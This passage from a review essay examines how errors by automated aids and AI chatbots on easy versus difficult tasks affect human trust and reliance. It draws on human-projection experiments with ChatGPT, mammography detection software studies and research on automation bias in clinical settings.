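That conclusion is too strong. The signal was larger when trust was higher, so it did not measure a loss of trust. People may react more to an error by an algorithm they trust. Trust and the signal may also have no direct connection. The more reliable algorithms made fewer errors, which could have increased the signal, and they performed better, which could have increased trust. The analysis that linked trust to the signal did not separate a direct connection from these effects of reliability.

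The experiment also had no difficult errors to compare with the easy ones, because anyone could see whether the light matched the arrow. Participants did not have to decide whether to follow an algorithm's advice, either. A better test would mix easy and difficult tasks, check that easy errors produce a larger awareness signal, and then see whether errors with larger signals reduce trust and reliance more.

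### Why would distrust spread to difficult tasks?

The main objection to the salience account is that noticing an error on one task does not explain why someone would distrust the aid on another. In the example of the two aids, the analyst noticed nine errors by aid A on 50 clear photographs and none on 50 blurred ones, and three errors by aid B, all on blurred photographs. If she kept a separate record for each kind of photograph, she would estimate A's accuracy on blurred photographs at 100% and B's at 94%. She would then rely more on A than on B for blurred photographs, and she would be right to, since B's true accuracy on them is only 80%. The participants in 2006 instead disagreed more on difficult trials with the aid that had made easy errors.

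One reply is that people keep a single record of each aid's performance, so their trust has low functional specificity. This is plausible, especially in a short experiment, but it is an extra assumption that does not follow from salience. Pescetelli and Yeung make this assumption in their models, which give each adviser one overall reliability score. Yang and colleagues and de Visser and colleagues asked participants for one overall rating of each aid, so their results cannot show whether people trusted it differently on different tasks.

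Another reply appeals to the all-or-none belief that a machine either works or is broken. Someone who believes this will distrust the machine on every task after one failure. But she should react the same way if she notices an error on a difficult task. If this version of the account is right, easy errors should affect operators no more than difficult ones whenever operators learn of every error.

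It may also be unfair to expect the analyst to keep separate records. She cannot check the aid's answers on most blurred photographs, so the absence of known errors there is weak evidence that it performs well. She can test it properly only on the clear photographs, and has to guess from them how it does on the rest. The errors she notices are then her evidence, but her distrust of the aid on blurred photographs also depends on her believing that an aid which fails on clear photographs will do no better on blurred ones.

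## The view that easy errors hurt because of what they imply about the machine

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, argue that people judge machines much as they judge one another. A teacher whose pupil cannot add 7 and 5 will expect the pupil to fail at calculus too. In their account, an easy error reduces trust because it is evidence of low ability, and a machine of low ability should do even worse on difficult tasks. That would explain why distrust spreads to the tasks where operators most need help, which the salience of easy errors alone does not explain.

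### Ability, difficulty and projection

Dreyfuss and Raux, economics researchers at Harvard, took their model from the theory behind standardised tests. Everyone who takes a test has a single level of ability in the subject, and each question has a level of difficulty. The chance of a correct answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The designers of the international school mathematics tests that supplied the questions for their experiments estimate pupils' ability with this formula:

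P(correct) = c + (1 - c) / (1 + e^(-a(θ - δ)))

Here θ is the pupil's ability and δ is the difficulty of the question. The number a measures how sharply the question separates able pupils from weak ones, and c is the chance of a correct guess.

With a = 1 and no guessing, a weak pupil (θ = 0) fails a question of difficulty 2 in 88% of attempts and an able pupil (θ = 2) in 50%, a ratio of less than two to one. On a question of difficulty -2, the failure rates are 12% and 2%, a ratio of more than six to one. Someone told only that one of the two failed the easy question can therefore be fairly confident that it was the weak pupil.

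Successes work the other way round. Both pupils nearly always get the easy question right, so a correct answer reveals little, while a correct answer to the difficult one is a good sign of ability. (This stops being true of multiple-choice questions so difficult that even able pupils have to guess, since a correct answer then shows only luck.)

None of this is peculiar to machines. What Dreyfuss and Raux add is an assumption about how people estimate the difficulty of a task for a machine:

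perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 - λ) × actual difficulty for the machine

The weight λ ranges from 0, where a person knows exactly which tasks are difficult for the machine, to 1, where she assumes they are the same tasks that are difficult for people. Dreyfuss and Raux call this tendency human projection in the 2025 version of the paper. They expect λ to be large when someone knows little about the machine, because she will fall back on a lifetime's knowledge of what people find difficult.

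### What one failure should tell an operator

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a machine is either able or weak, and its operator thinks the two equally likely. An able machine gets 98% of easy tasks and 60% of difficult ones right, while a weak machine gets 70% of easy tasks and 30% of difficult ones right.

The operator sees the machine fail once. She began with even odds, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the machine is able is the able machine's failure rate divided by the sum of the two failure rates. After an easy failure that is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%. After a difficult failure it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.70), or about 36%.

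| What the operator has seen | Chance that the machine is able | Expected success on the next difficult task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| Failure on an easy task | 6% | 32% |
| Failure on a difficult task | 36% | 41% |
| Success on an easy task | 58% | 48% |
| Success on a difficult task | 67% | 50% |

The last column is the relevant one for the 2006 experiments. A failure on an easy task lowers the operator's expectations for difficult tasks by 13 percentage points, while a failure on a difficult task lowers them by only 4. The operator is reasoning correctly and remembers which kind of task went wrong.

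The result depends heavily on how often an able machine fails easy tasks. If it failed 10% of them instead of 2%, the chance that a machine was able after failing an easy task would be 25%, much closer to the 36% after failing a difficult one. Able people also make easy errors, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophy paper about whether language models have minds, warns against denying that a person or a model has a capacity because of isolated failures. One of its examples is that people readily answer the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

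The operator's judgment of the machine also depends on what she learns afterwards. In the example, each success on a difficult task doubles the odds that the machine is able, so four of them would outweigh one easy failure, but only if she knows they were successes.

All of this assumes that the machine, like a person, does better on the tasks people find easy. Suppose instead that its accuracy doesn't depend on how difficult people find a task, so that an able machine gets 80% of all tasks right and a weak one 50%. After a failure on either an easy or a difficult task, the chance that the machine is able is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50), or 29%, and the operator should expect it to get the next difficult task right 59% of the time. If she reasons as in the first example, she will expect a success rate of only 32% after an easy failure. If she gets about half of the difficult tasks right by herself,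 the result will be disuse.

Most real machines probably lie somewhere between these cases. Averaging the success rates from the two examples gives a machine that partly shares people's difficulties. Such a machine has a 22% chance of being able after an easy failure and a 33% chance after a difficult one. Operators would still be right to react more strongly to the easy failure, but the gap is 12 points instead of 30, so they could badly misjudge how much more strongly to react.

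### Judging ChatGPT on school mathematics

To find out whether people reason like this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks of known difficulty. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions, from 4th-grade arithmetic to final-year high school mathematics, and had 1,342 adults answer some of them. They measured a question's difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. About 95% of answers were right on the easiest tenth of the questions and 21% on the hardest tenth.

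They then put all the questions to ChatGPT (the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5). It answered 82% correctly, and human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results. It failed about as often on questions that almost every adult could answer as on questions that most adults got wrong. The pattern was weaker in Google's chatbot Bard, whose success rate fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points of difficulty. So even in 2023 the complete lack of a connection was specific to one model, which developers have since replaced many times.

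In the main experiment, 222 people judged another person and 911 judged ChatGPT. Each participant tried ten questions and estimated the chance that a random participant or ChatGPT had got each one right, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers never used the word "difficulty", and those who judged ChatGPT saw no mention of human test-takers.

On average, people estimated ChatGPT's performance very accurately, at 80% when the true figure was 82%. But their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the most difficult, while its performance hardly changed. They overrated it on easy questions and underrated it on difficult ones before they had seen it make any errors. Their estimates explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, compared with 39% for estimates of other people's performance.

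Difficulty had about half as much influence on estimates for ChatGPT as on estimates for people. One possible reason is that participants only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Another is that they thought ChatGPT was more able, and very able people also do well on most difficult questions. Dreyfuss and Raux checked the second explanation by looking at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. These participants' estimates for people depended on difficulty about as much as the estimates for ChatGPT did, so at least some of the difference seems to come from higher expectations of ChatGPT.

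The next stage tested the effect of seeing an error. Participants estimated the chance that a person or ChatGPT would correctly answer one of the most difficult questions. They then learned whether the same person or ChatGPT had got a different question right, either an easy or a difficult one, and revised their estimate. Because everyone learned the result, differences in their reactions could not be explained by participants noticing some errors and missing others.

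Estimates fell less after a failure on a more difficult question. Each extra point of difficulty reduced the fall by about 0.16 percentage points when participants were judging people and by about 0.07 when they were judging ChatGPT. On average, 9% of people had got the easy questions wrong and 77% the difficult ones. Over that range, failing an easy question would therefore lower estimates by about 11 percentage points more than failing a difficult one for a person, and by about 5 points more for ChatGPT.

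The effect for ChatGPT is statistically significant but small, and much smaller than the effect of successes. A correct answer to a difficult question raised estimates for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a correct answer to an easy one. If these results carry over to operators, an aid's successes on difficult tasks raise operators' estimates of it more than its failures on easy tasks lower them, provided that operators hear about both.

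Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this may be because people also generalise directly between similar tasks. Participants had to predict the result on a difficult question, so a failure on another difficult question was relevant whatever it implied about general ability. This would lower estimates after a difficult failure and hide part of the extra harm from an easy one. Similarly, if the analyst looking at a blurred photograph knows that the aid has failed on other blurred photographs, she has a direct reason to doubt it without needing a theory about its general ability.

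The effect may have been exaggerated because participants judging ChatGPT saw a screenshot of its full answer, which was included because some of its failures were otherwise hard to believe. Seeing a wrong answer to a simple sum, with several lines of confident working, might lower someone's opinion more than just being told of an error. Fewer than a quarter of the participants had ever used an AI system, and each saw a single result, so the experiment shows only how people start to form an opinion. Anthis and colleagues nevertheless cite the finding to support their prediction about easy errors.

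### Sixty rounds of delegation

If people assume that a single level of ability determines how well a machine does on both easy and difficult tasks, they should sometimes trust it too much as well as too little. Imagine a firm whose worker gets 90% of easy tasks and 45% of difficult tasks right, and a machine that gets 70% of both right. The firm should give the machine only the difficult tasks. But if the firm sees the machine get 70% of those right and judges it as it would a worker, the firm will conclude that the machine must get more than 90% of easy tasks right, and will hand those over too.

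Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this result. In their model, a firm that completely projects human difficulty onto the machine never settles on using it for only one kind of task, even when that would be most profitable. A firm with a low opinion of the machine may never use it, and so never see evidence that its opinion was wrong. As machines improve, such firms adopt them too late and then use them for too many tasks. Human projection therefore leads to both disuse and misuse, and the misuse occurs on easy tasks, where people would have done better alone.

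Their second experiment tested whether people behave like the firm. Participants saw 60 questions, half of them easy and half difficult, and delegated each to another person or to a machine. They learned whether the person or machine they chose had answered correctly, and earned 3 cents if so. Finally, they decided whether to use the machine from then on for all the questions, for none or for only one kind. Of the questions participants gave it, the machine got about a third of each kind wrong, so the best choice was to use it only for the difficult ones. Some participants read a description of the machine in human-like terms, while others read about a "black box".

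The description made little difference on difficult questions. Participants gave the machine about 22 of the 30 with the human-like description and 21 with the black-box description. On easy questions, where people were the better choice, participants gave the machine 14 with the human-like description and fewer than 10 with the black-box description.

The evidence on the final decision is mixed. In a first sample of 309 people, those given the black-box description were less likely to choose the machine for everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Some participants misjudged which questions people find harder, which complicates the test because they would project the wrong difficulty onto the machine. In a second sample, the black-box description did lead more people to the best choice, but the two groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the result needs repeating before it guides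 product design.

Before the first round, people with the human-like description expected the machine to get 89% of easy questions right, compared with 75% among people with the black-box description. They might have given it more easy questions because they thought more highly of it, rather than because of projection.

A better test of projection is whether people who rate the machine highly on easy questions also rate it highly on difficult ones. In the larger sample, at the end of the 60 rounds, people in the human-like group whose estimates for easy questions were 10 points higher gave estimates for difficult questions that were 2.6 points higher on average. In the black-box group, the corresponding difference was only 0.7 points. People who thought of the machine in human terms were more inclined to judge it as generally good or bad.

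Even so, the human-like group learned a good deal. At the start, they expected the machine to do 10 points better on easy questions than on difficult ones. By the end, they expected it to get 71% of the easy questions and 70% of the difficult ones right, which was close to the truth, so on average they no longer believed that the machine shared people's difficulties. This took 60 rounds with only two kinds of question to keep track of, and participants received feedback on every question they delegated, which operators in some jobs don't get.

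### Unreasonable answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the pregnancy and parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer that the website's staff have already checked, so its mistakes are good answers to the wrong question. When two parents asked which car seat was best, one received advice on where in the car to install it and the other on choosing a brand of baby food. Neither answer was useful, but a tired human adviser might conceivably give the first.

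The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges like this one. In each pair, both parents wanted to know the same thing, and Dewey misunderstood both. Other parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question the same way. The two answers in each pair had the same median usefulness score but differed in how reasonable the mistake seemed.

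In the experiment, 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to conceive read three useful answers from a chatbot and then two useless ones. The useless answers were the more reasonable mistakes for 451 people and the less reasonable ones for the other 454. Both groups then trusted the chatbot less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, but after the less reasonable mistakes the fall in estimated accuracy was 80% larger and the fall in trust 75% larger. The same chatbot had made all the mistakes, so its true accuracy was the same for both groups.

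At the end of the experiment, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Among those who did not already know the website, 49% chose the chatbot after the more reasonable mistakes and 39% after the less reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.4% of the first group and 0.9% of the second used it. These percentages represent only about 15 and 4 people, but hardly any other study of the subject has measured use of a real product. Raux (2024), in *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, registered the prediction about the choice of link before the experiment began. He also expected weaker effects among people who knew AI systems well.

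This experiment varied how reasonable an error looked but not how difficult the task was, since the two parents in each pair had asked essentially the same question. An answer about baby food resembles an easy error in that no competent person would give it. The result supports the broad idea that people judge a machine's mistakes by human standards, but it does not show that errors on easy questions do more harm than errors on difficult ones.

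The match on usefulness was also imperfect. In all five pairs, parents rated the more reasonable mistake slightly more useful on average. For two answers about eating chicken salad in pregnancy, for example, the average scores were 2.69 and 2.12 out of 5. None of these differences was statistically significant, but only about 26 parents rated each answer, and five differences in the same direction are unlikely to be chance alone. Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for usefulness, which should remove most of the problem, but some of the remaining effect could come from readers finding the baby food answer slightly less useful.

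### A sensible default or a bias?

Dreyfuss and Raux do not say whether human projection is irrational, but Harvard Griffin GSAS's profile *Raphaël Raux* describes people who "mistakenly project" human thinking onto AI. Projection can be defended on the grounds that most users know little about the machine. Someone with a new aid has seen only a few results and doesn't know how it was built. By treating it like a person, she can draw conclusions about hundreds of tasks from one or two observations. Keeping a separate record for each kind of task would eventually be more accurate, but it takes many observations, and until she has them she still has to decide whether to follow the aid.

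The assumption is also often roughly true. Language models learn from what people have written, so it would be odd if they had nothing in common with people. *HUME* (2025) compared people with nine language models on 19 combinations of task and language, and found an average correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance. *RIDE* (2025) found that models less often solved the mathematics problems that people rated as harder, with a correlation of about −0.52. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that sentence structures that are hard for people to understand are also hard for language models, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

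A correlation of that size supports a weaker version of the inference, as in the example of a machine that shares some of people's difficulties. It would not justify treating an easy error as almost conclusive. The result from *HUME* also compares whole tasks, and a model may do worse on the tasks that people do worse on, yet fail on different items within each task. An analyst who works with one kind of photograph all day needs to know whether the machine and people find the same items difficult.

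Some questions are hard for models for reasons that don't affect people. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia entry of its own, while people's success hardly changed. If a model misses a question about a well-known local dish, the error may reflect a gap in its training data rather than a lack of ability.

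*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies in which AI systems graded pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed with one another and how well models agreed with them. It warns against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty". However, agreement between graders is only a loose measure of difficulty, because graders may disagree when the marking instructions are vague, even if none finds the work difficult.

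*The Shared Word* (2026) has evidence for both sides. It tested models on Dutch word puzzles, grouped by how many of three human attempts had succeeded. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three attempts had missed and 47% of those that all three had solved. Most other models also did better on the puzzles that people could solve. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three attempts had missed. People who expected it to struggle where they did would badly underrate it on the puzzles where they needed help.

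Those who call projection a bias can also cite people's poor predictions about machines. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2024) in which participants saw how a person or a language model had done on one task and predicted performance on another. They predicted well for people and poorly for language models. One would expect this result if people judge language models by a method that works for humans but not for models. But poor predictions don't prove bad reasoning, since a machine's performance may be hard to predict by any method.

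It would be more telling if people kept the assumption after seeing evidence against it, and *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found something close to this. Its participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely correlated, and continued to do so after observing that they were not. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants worked with an AI on unrelated tasks for which the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 30%, 60% or 90%. When participants' opinion of the AI on one task was 10 points higher, their opinion at the start of the next task was about 3 to 4 points higher. This does not seem excessive, because users of an unfamiliar system have some reason to think that a product that does well at one thing will be decent at another, and these users carried over less than half of the difference.

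The results of Dreyfuss and Raux's own delegation experiment conflict with those of the 2023 study, because average estimates for easy and difficult questions converged within 60 rounds. The simplicity of their task may explain the difference. People who face only two kinds of question and get regular feedback can see that a machine has no trouble with what they find difficult. When tasks are more varied and feedback is patchy, operators have to rely on their initial assumption, and they can be wrong for a long time about an aid with what researchers call jagged capability. The charge of bias is therefore strongest against operators who have ignored the evidence available to them, and there is little sign yet that most people do this. For other operators, projection is a reasonable first guess that their jobs give them little chance to correct.

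## The view that difficult errors do more harm because they go uncaught

Both explanations so far concern how an easy error affects the operator's opinion of the aid, while the opposing view concerns how an error affects the immediate decision. If the aid misses a truck parked in full sun, the analyst still sees the truck and reports it, so the error does no harm. If the aid misses a truck under trees in a blurred photograph, she may miss it too and report the ground as empty. No one else checks the aid, so the error then goes uncorrected and affects the outcome.

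To illustrate with invented numbers, the analyst working alone might find 99% of vehicles in clear photographs and 60% in blurred ones. When the aid wrongly leaves a vehicle unmarked, she finds 97% in clear photographs and 35% in blurred ones. The aid's error therefore makes her miss 2 more vehicles in 100 in clear photographs and 25 more in 100 in blurred ones. The gap is wider still when these results are compared with those she would get from a working aid. A correct mark might have raised her success on blurred photographs to 95% but could hardly have helped on clear ones.

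This argument has a limit, because wrong advice can only do harm where the operator would otherwise have been right. If she finds 5% of vehicles in thick fog on her own, wrong all-clears can make her miss at most 5 more in every 100. Compared with her performance alone, the aid's errors should therefore do the most harm on moderately difficult tasks, where she often succeeds but is not sure enough of herself to disagree with the aid.

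### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means not checking enough on an aid that usually works. Automation bias means following an aid's wrong advice (a commission error) or missing something because the aid did not flag it (an omission error).

In the review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. An operator with several tasks cannot watch all of them closely. Each time she checks a reliable aid she finds nothing wrong, so she gives more of her attention to the tasks that seem to need it. According to the review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation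 bias. That now looks too pessimistic, since *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) reports that telling people about an aid's drawbacks reduced their over-reliance on it while preserving its benefits.

Inattention is not the only cause of commission errors. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) distinguish operators who never look at the data that would expose the wrong advice from those who look but discount it and those who look without taking it in. They also describe two earlier experiments in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who followed it had not checked it properly.

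*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) argues that operators are often not at fault, although the word "complacency" implies that they are. An operator who has learned that an aid rarely misses a target has good reason to search less carefully where it marks nothing. She may also shift her decision criterion, demanding more evidence before she reports a target the aid has left unmarked. And when a case is very uncertain and she has no better source, she may rely on the aid more than usual even if she does not trust it. If that is right, people will follow difficult errors regardless of how much they say they trust the aid.

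### Easy failures that go unnoticed

The argument for worrying more about difficult errors depends on operators catching the easy ones. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested something close to this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. Participants supervised automation that failed only once in a half-hour session, either early or late, during simple or complex tasks. In the most demanding condition, they steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Only about half noticed when the system stopped monitoring them, and they were less likely to notice late in the session than early.

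Anyone who looks at a gauge can easily see that it has drifted out of range. In an earlier experiment with similar tasks, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected such failures well when monitoring the gauges was their only job. Participants in the 1996 study missed an easy error because they were looking at something else.

Looking at other sources of information does not always stop operators from following a faulty aid. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues describe experiments in which students monitored a simulated flight with an imperfect aid and other instruments. The researchers told the students that the other instruments were completely reliable, but many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

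An error on an easy task is harmless only if the operator catches it. A pilot doing three jobs at once may miss an automated system's error on the simplest one and let it affect the outcome. The argument that difficult errors do more harm is strongest when the operator has one task and gives it her full attention, because she should then catch most of the easy errors.

### Cancers the software did not mark

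In breast screening, for example, specialist readers examine mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might contain a cancer, so that the reader does not overlook them. It is not supposed to help the reader decide whether a suspicious area is cancer.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases with the software's marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many that the software had missed. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places in 11, and left 9 unmarked. The readers recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers then gave the same cases, without the marks, to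 19 other readers.

| What the software did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Left the case unmarked | 21% | 46% |

The last row is the main evidence for the opposing view. Readers without the software found fewer than half of the unmarked cancers, so these were difficult errors, and readers with the software found fewer than half as many as those without it. Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Six senior readers re-examined the films knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers excluded six cancers based on their comments. Of the remaining unmarked cancers, readers found 33% with the software and 54% without it.

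The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with the software also did 9 percentage points worse on correctly marked cancers. Chance could explain that difference, but these readers could also have been weaker or more cautious. If they were, the wrong output accounts for perhaps 16 of the 25 points in the last row.

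The other results would be consistent with readers being more cautious about recalling people when they used the software. Readers with the software recalled 52% of all the cancers and 10% of the healthy cases, compared with 68% and 14% for readers without it. Those averages give a criterion, c, of about 0.62 with the software and 0.31 without it, and a d' of 1.33 with it and 1.55 without it. Most of the difference is therefore that readers with the software required more evidence before recalling someone. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers saw a doubtful feature, noticed that the software had not marked it, and decided it was nothing.

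They had learned to do this in an earlier trial of the same software, in which all 20 had taken part. That trial used three sets of 60 cases. In each set the software left only 1 or 2 cancers and 6 to 11 healthy cases unmarked, so a film without marks was usually healthy. In the new set it left 9 cancers and 18 healthy cases unmarked.

Few readers seem to have noticed the change, though only ten returned the questionnaire about it. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, when it had missed two thirds instead of about one third. Five found its marks more useful than before. An aid can evidently make many difficult errors without losing its users' good opinion, as the salience account predicts.

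The test set was artificial, with far more cancers and software failures than a clinic would see. Patient Care reported that a separate mammography study found a smaller effect in the same direction. When the software had not marked a visible mass that proved to be cancer within a year, doctors identified 37.4% of the cancers without its help and 30.1% with it. When it had marked the mass, they identified about 83% either way. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes both misses and false alarms becoming more common when such software fails.

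### Which readers lost most?

The earlier trial had found no overall effect of the software on 50 readers, who each read all 180 cases with and without it. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, suspected that benefits and harms had cancelled out. They measured the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers by the proportion of readers who missed it without the software, which is the right measure for this subject. They scored each reader by the proportion of cancers she recalled minus the proportion of healthy cases she recalled.

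The software increased the 44 less skilled readers' recall of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. But it reduced the six most skilled readers' recall of the 15 difficult cancers, where skill mattered most, by 14.5 points, from about 40% to 26%. This was lower than the 29% of difficult cancers that the other readers recalled without the software.

Povyakalo and colleagues also fitted a curve relating the software's effect to skill and difficulty. For the most skilled reader, the greatest loss came on cancers that half of all readers missed, where the estimated chance of recall fell from 74% to 51%. In a similar curve for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, the greatest loss came at a difficulty of 62%, where the chance fell from 47% to 31%. The software had no clear effect on cancers that more than nine in ten readers missed, where recall was already too low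 to fall much further. This pattern fits the idea that errors do the most harm at middling difficulty, although the largest effect on a fitted curve tends to be an overestimate.

These results need more caution than the earlier ones. The researchers drew the lines between easy and difficult cancers, and between more and less skilled readers, after they had seen where the software seemed to help and hinder. The loss among the best readers amounts to about 13 decisions out of 89. Some of it may be due to chance, because the six readers with the best scores without the software will include some who did better than they usually would. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this because readers' skill scores were not significantly related to the share of cancers they recalled, but with only 50 readers that is weak evidence. They also found no significant effect when they looked separately at the cancers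 the software had marked correctly and incorrectly, so the trial cannot show that missing marks caused the loss.

In the trial, the software correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones, where its users most needed help. An aid that has trouble with the same cases as its operators makes most of its errors where they are least likely to catch them.

It is less clear that skilled people are generally the most vulnerable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. But experience is not the same as skill, and these figures compare wrong suggestions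 with right ones, not with no suggestions, so the drop includes the loss of help as well as the harm done by the wrong suggestion.

### The electronic prescribing experiment

One experiment appears to count against the idea that difficulty matters. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs for nine imaginary patients. Each list of drugs included one that would harm the patient. In some scenarios the software gave a correct alert, in others it gave no alerts, and in the rest it missed the harmful drug and warned against a safe one. The simpler scenarios had three drugs and six pieces of information, and the complex ones had eight drugs and seventeen pieces.

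Students did much worse when the software was wrong. In the simpler scenarios, 46% missed the harmful drug without the software's help, and 79% missed it when the software failed to flag it. In the complex scenarios, the figures were 48% and 75%. Complexity did not significantly affect how often students missed the harmful drug or followed the false warning.

This is a poor test because the complex scenarios were longer but not more difficult in the relevant sense, as Lyell and colleagues recognise. The first figure in each pair shows that students working alone missed the harmful drug almost as often in the simpler scenarios as in the complex ones. At both levels, all the students could also check a wrong alert by looking up the drug in a reference built into the system. That may matter because, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), people defer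 more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify.

A study by Goddard and colleagues (2014), which Lyell and colleagues cite, is more of a problem for the opposing view. General practitioners chose prescriptions for scenarios that a panel had graded by difficulty. Difficulty affected how well they did alone but not how often they made commission errors. Two effects may have offset each other. On difficult scenarios, doctors are less sure of themselves and more easily led, but they also have fewer correct answers to abandon. The number of times they changed a right answer to a wrong one could therefore stay level even if they were more likely to abandon each right answer.

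### Professionals with wrong AI advice

Recent experiments confirm that wrong AI advice misleads professionals, but few separate easy cases from difficult ones. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often leave difficulty out when they measure reliance.

The clearest figures come from cases that people often get wrong on their own. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), professionals judging dermatology cases were right 51% of the time on their own and 44% of the time after misleading AI advice. Non-experts' accuracy on an art task fell from 51% to 34%. The professionals kept about 85% of their correct answers after bad advice, and the non-experts kept about 67%. Both groups started from the same accuracy, so the harm an error does depends on how readily people give way to bad advice as well as on the difficulty of the task. The two tasks differed in too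 many ways to show that expertise made the difference.

Aids built with modern AI can share their users' weaknesses, as the mammography software did. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave good treatment advice overall but did worse on complex cases. Physicians working alone chose the best treatment in only 47% of decisions on such cases. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), an AI read each mammogram first and a human reader second. The human readers missed 45 cancers, of which the AI had missed 32 and flagged 13. Many of those readers might have missed the 32 without any AI, so the figure does not measure automation bias, but it does show that the second reader often failed to catch the first reader's errors.

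Other results are harder to interpret because AI tends to make errors on difficult cases. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Some of that gap may exist because the cases the software got wrong were harder. The ten clinicians interviewed for *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) seemed to find the cases that the AI got wrong much more difficult than the rest. Only a comparison with people working on the same cases without the AI can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the case's difficulty.

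Two further studies suggest that operators who recognise an error do not always correct it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors read breast images with risk estimates from an AI. When the estimate was wrong but the trainee had still put the image in the right category, the trainee changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the AI's estimate in 19.4% of cases. In a pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), the participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

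### The later cost of an error that somebody caught

Someone who takes the 2006 results seriously can accept most of this and still deny that difficult errors do more harm overall. If the aid misses a vehicle in full sun, the analyst may overrule its correct marks on blurred photographs for the rest of the week and leave all those vehicles out of her reports. If she never notices an error, she misses one vehicle and relies on the aid as much as before, which is appropriate if the aid is right about most blurred photographs.

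Some evidence supports this reply. In the spacecraft experiment, participants who saw the aid fail checked it more carefully for the rest of the session. People who resist bad advice may also resist good advice. In the art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, the participants who did best when the AI misled them tended to do worse when it was right, with a correlation of about -0.42.

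A lasting change in reliance can also be useful if it means that operators check more carefully. The mammography readers had learned to take an unmarked film as reassurance, and a few obvious misses during the first trial might have taught them to keep searching. They might then have found more of the cancers that readers without the software found.

More checking helps only where the operator can tell whether the aid is right. A reader who searches an unmarked film again may find a cancer that she would otherwise have missed. An analyst looking at a badly blurred photograph cannot judge the aid's mark however long she looks, so greater suspicion only makes her overrule the aid more often. Whether she then misses more vehicles or makes fewer false reports depends on how often the aid is right about such photographs.

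## The view that a learnable pattern of errors matters more than easiness

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may be comfortable with a machine that fails at easy tasks, as long as they can tell where it will fail. They came to favour this view when their experiment did not show the effect they had predicted from errors on easy tasks. An analyst who cannot tell whether an aid is right about a particular blurred photograph may still know how often it is right about photographs of that kind, and that can be enough to decide when to follow it.

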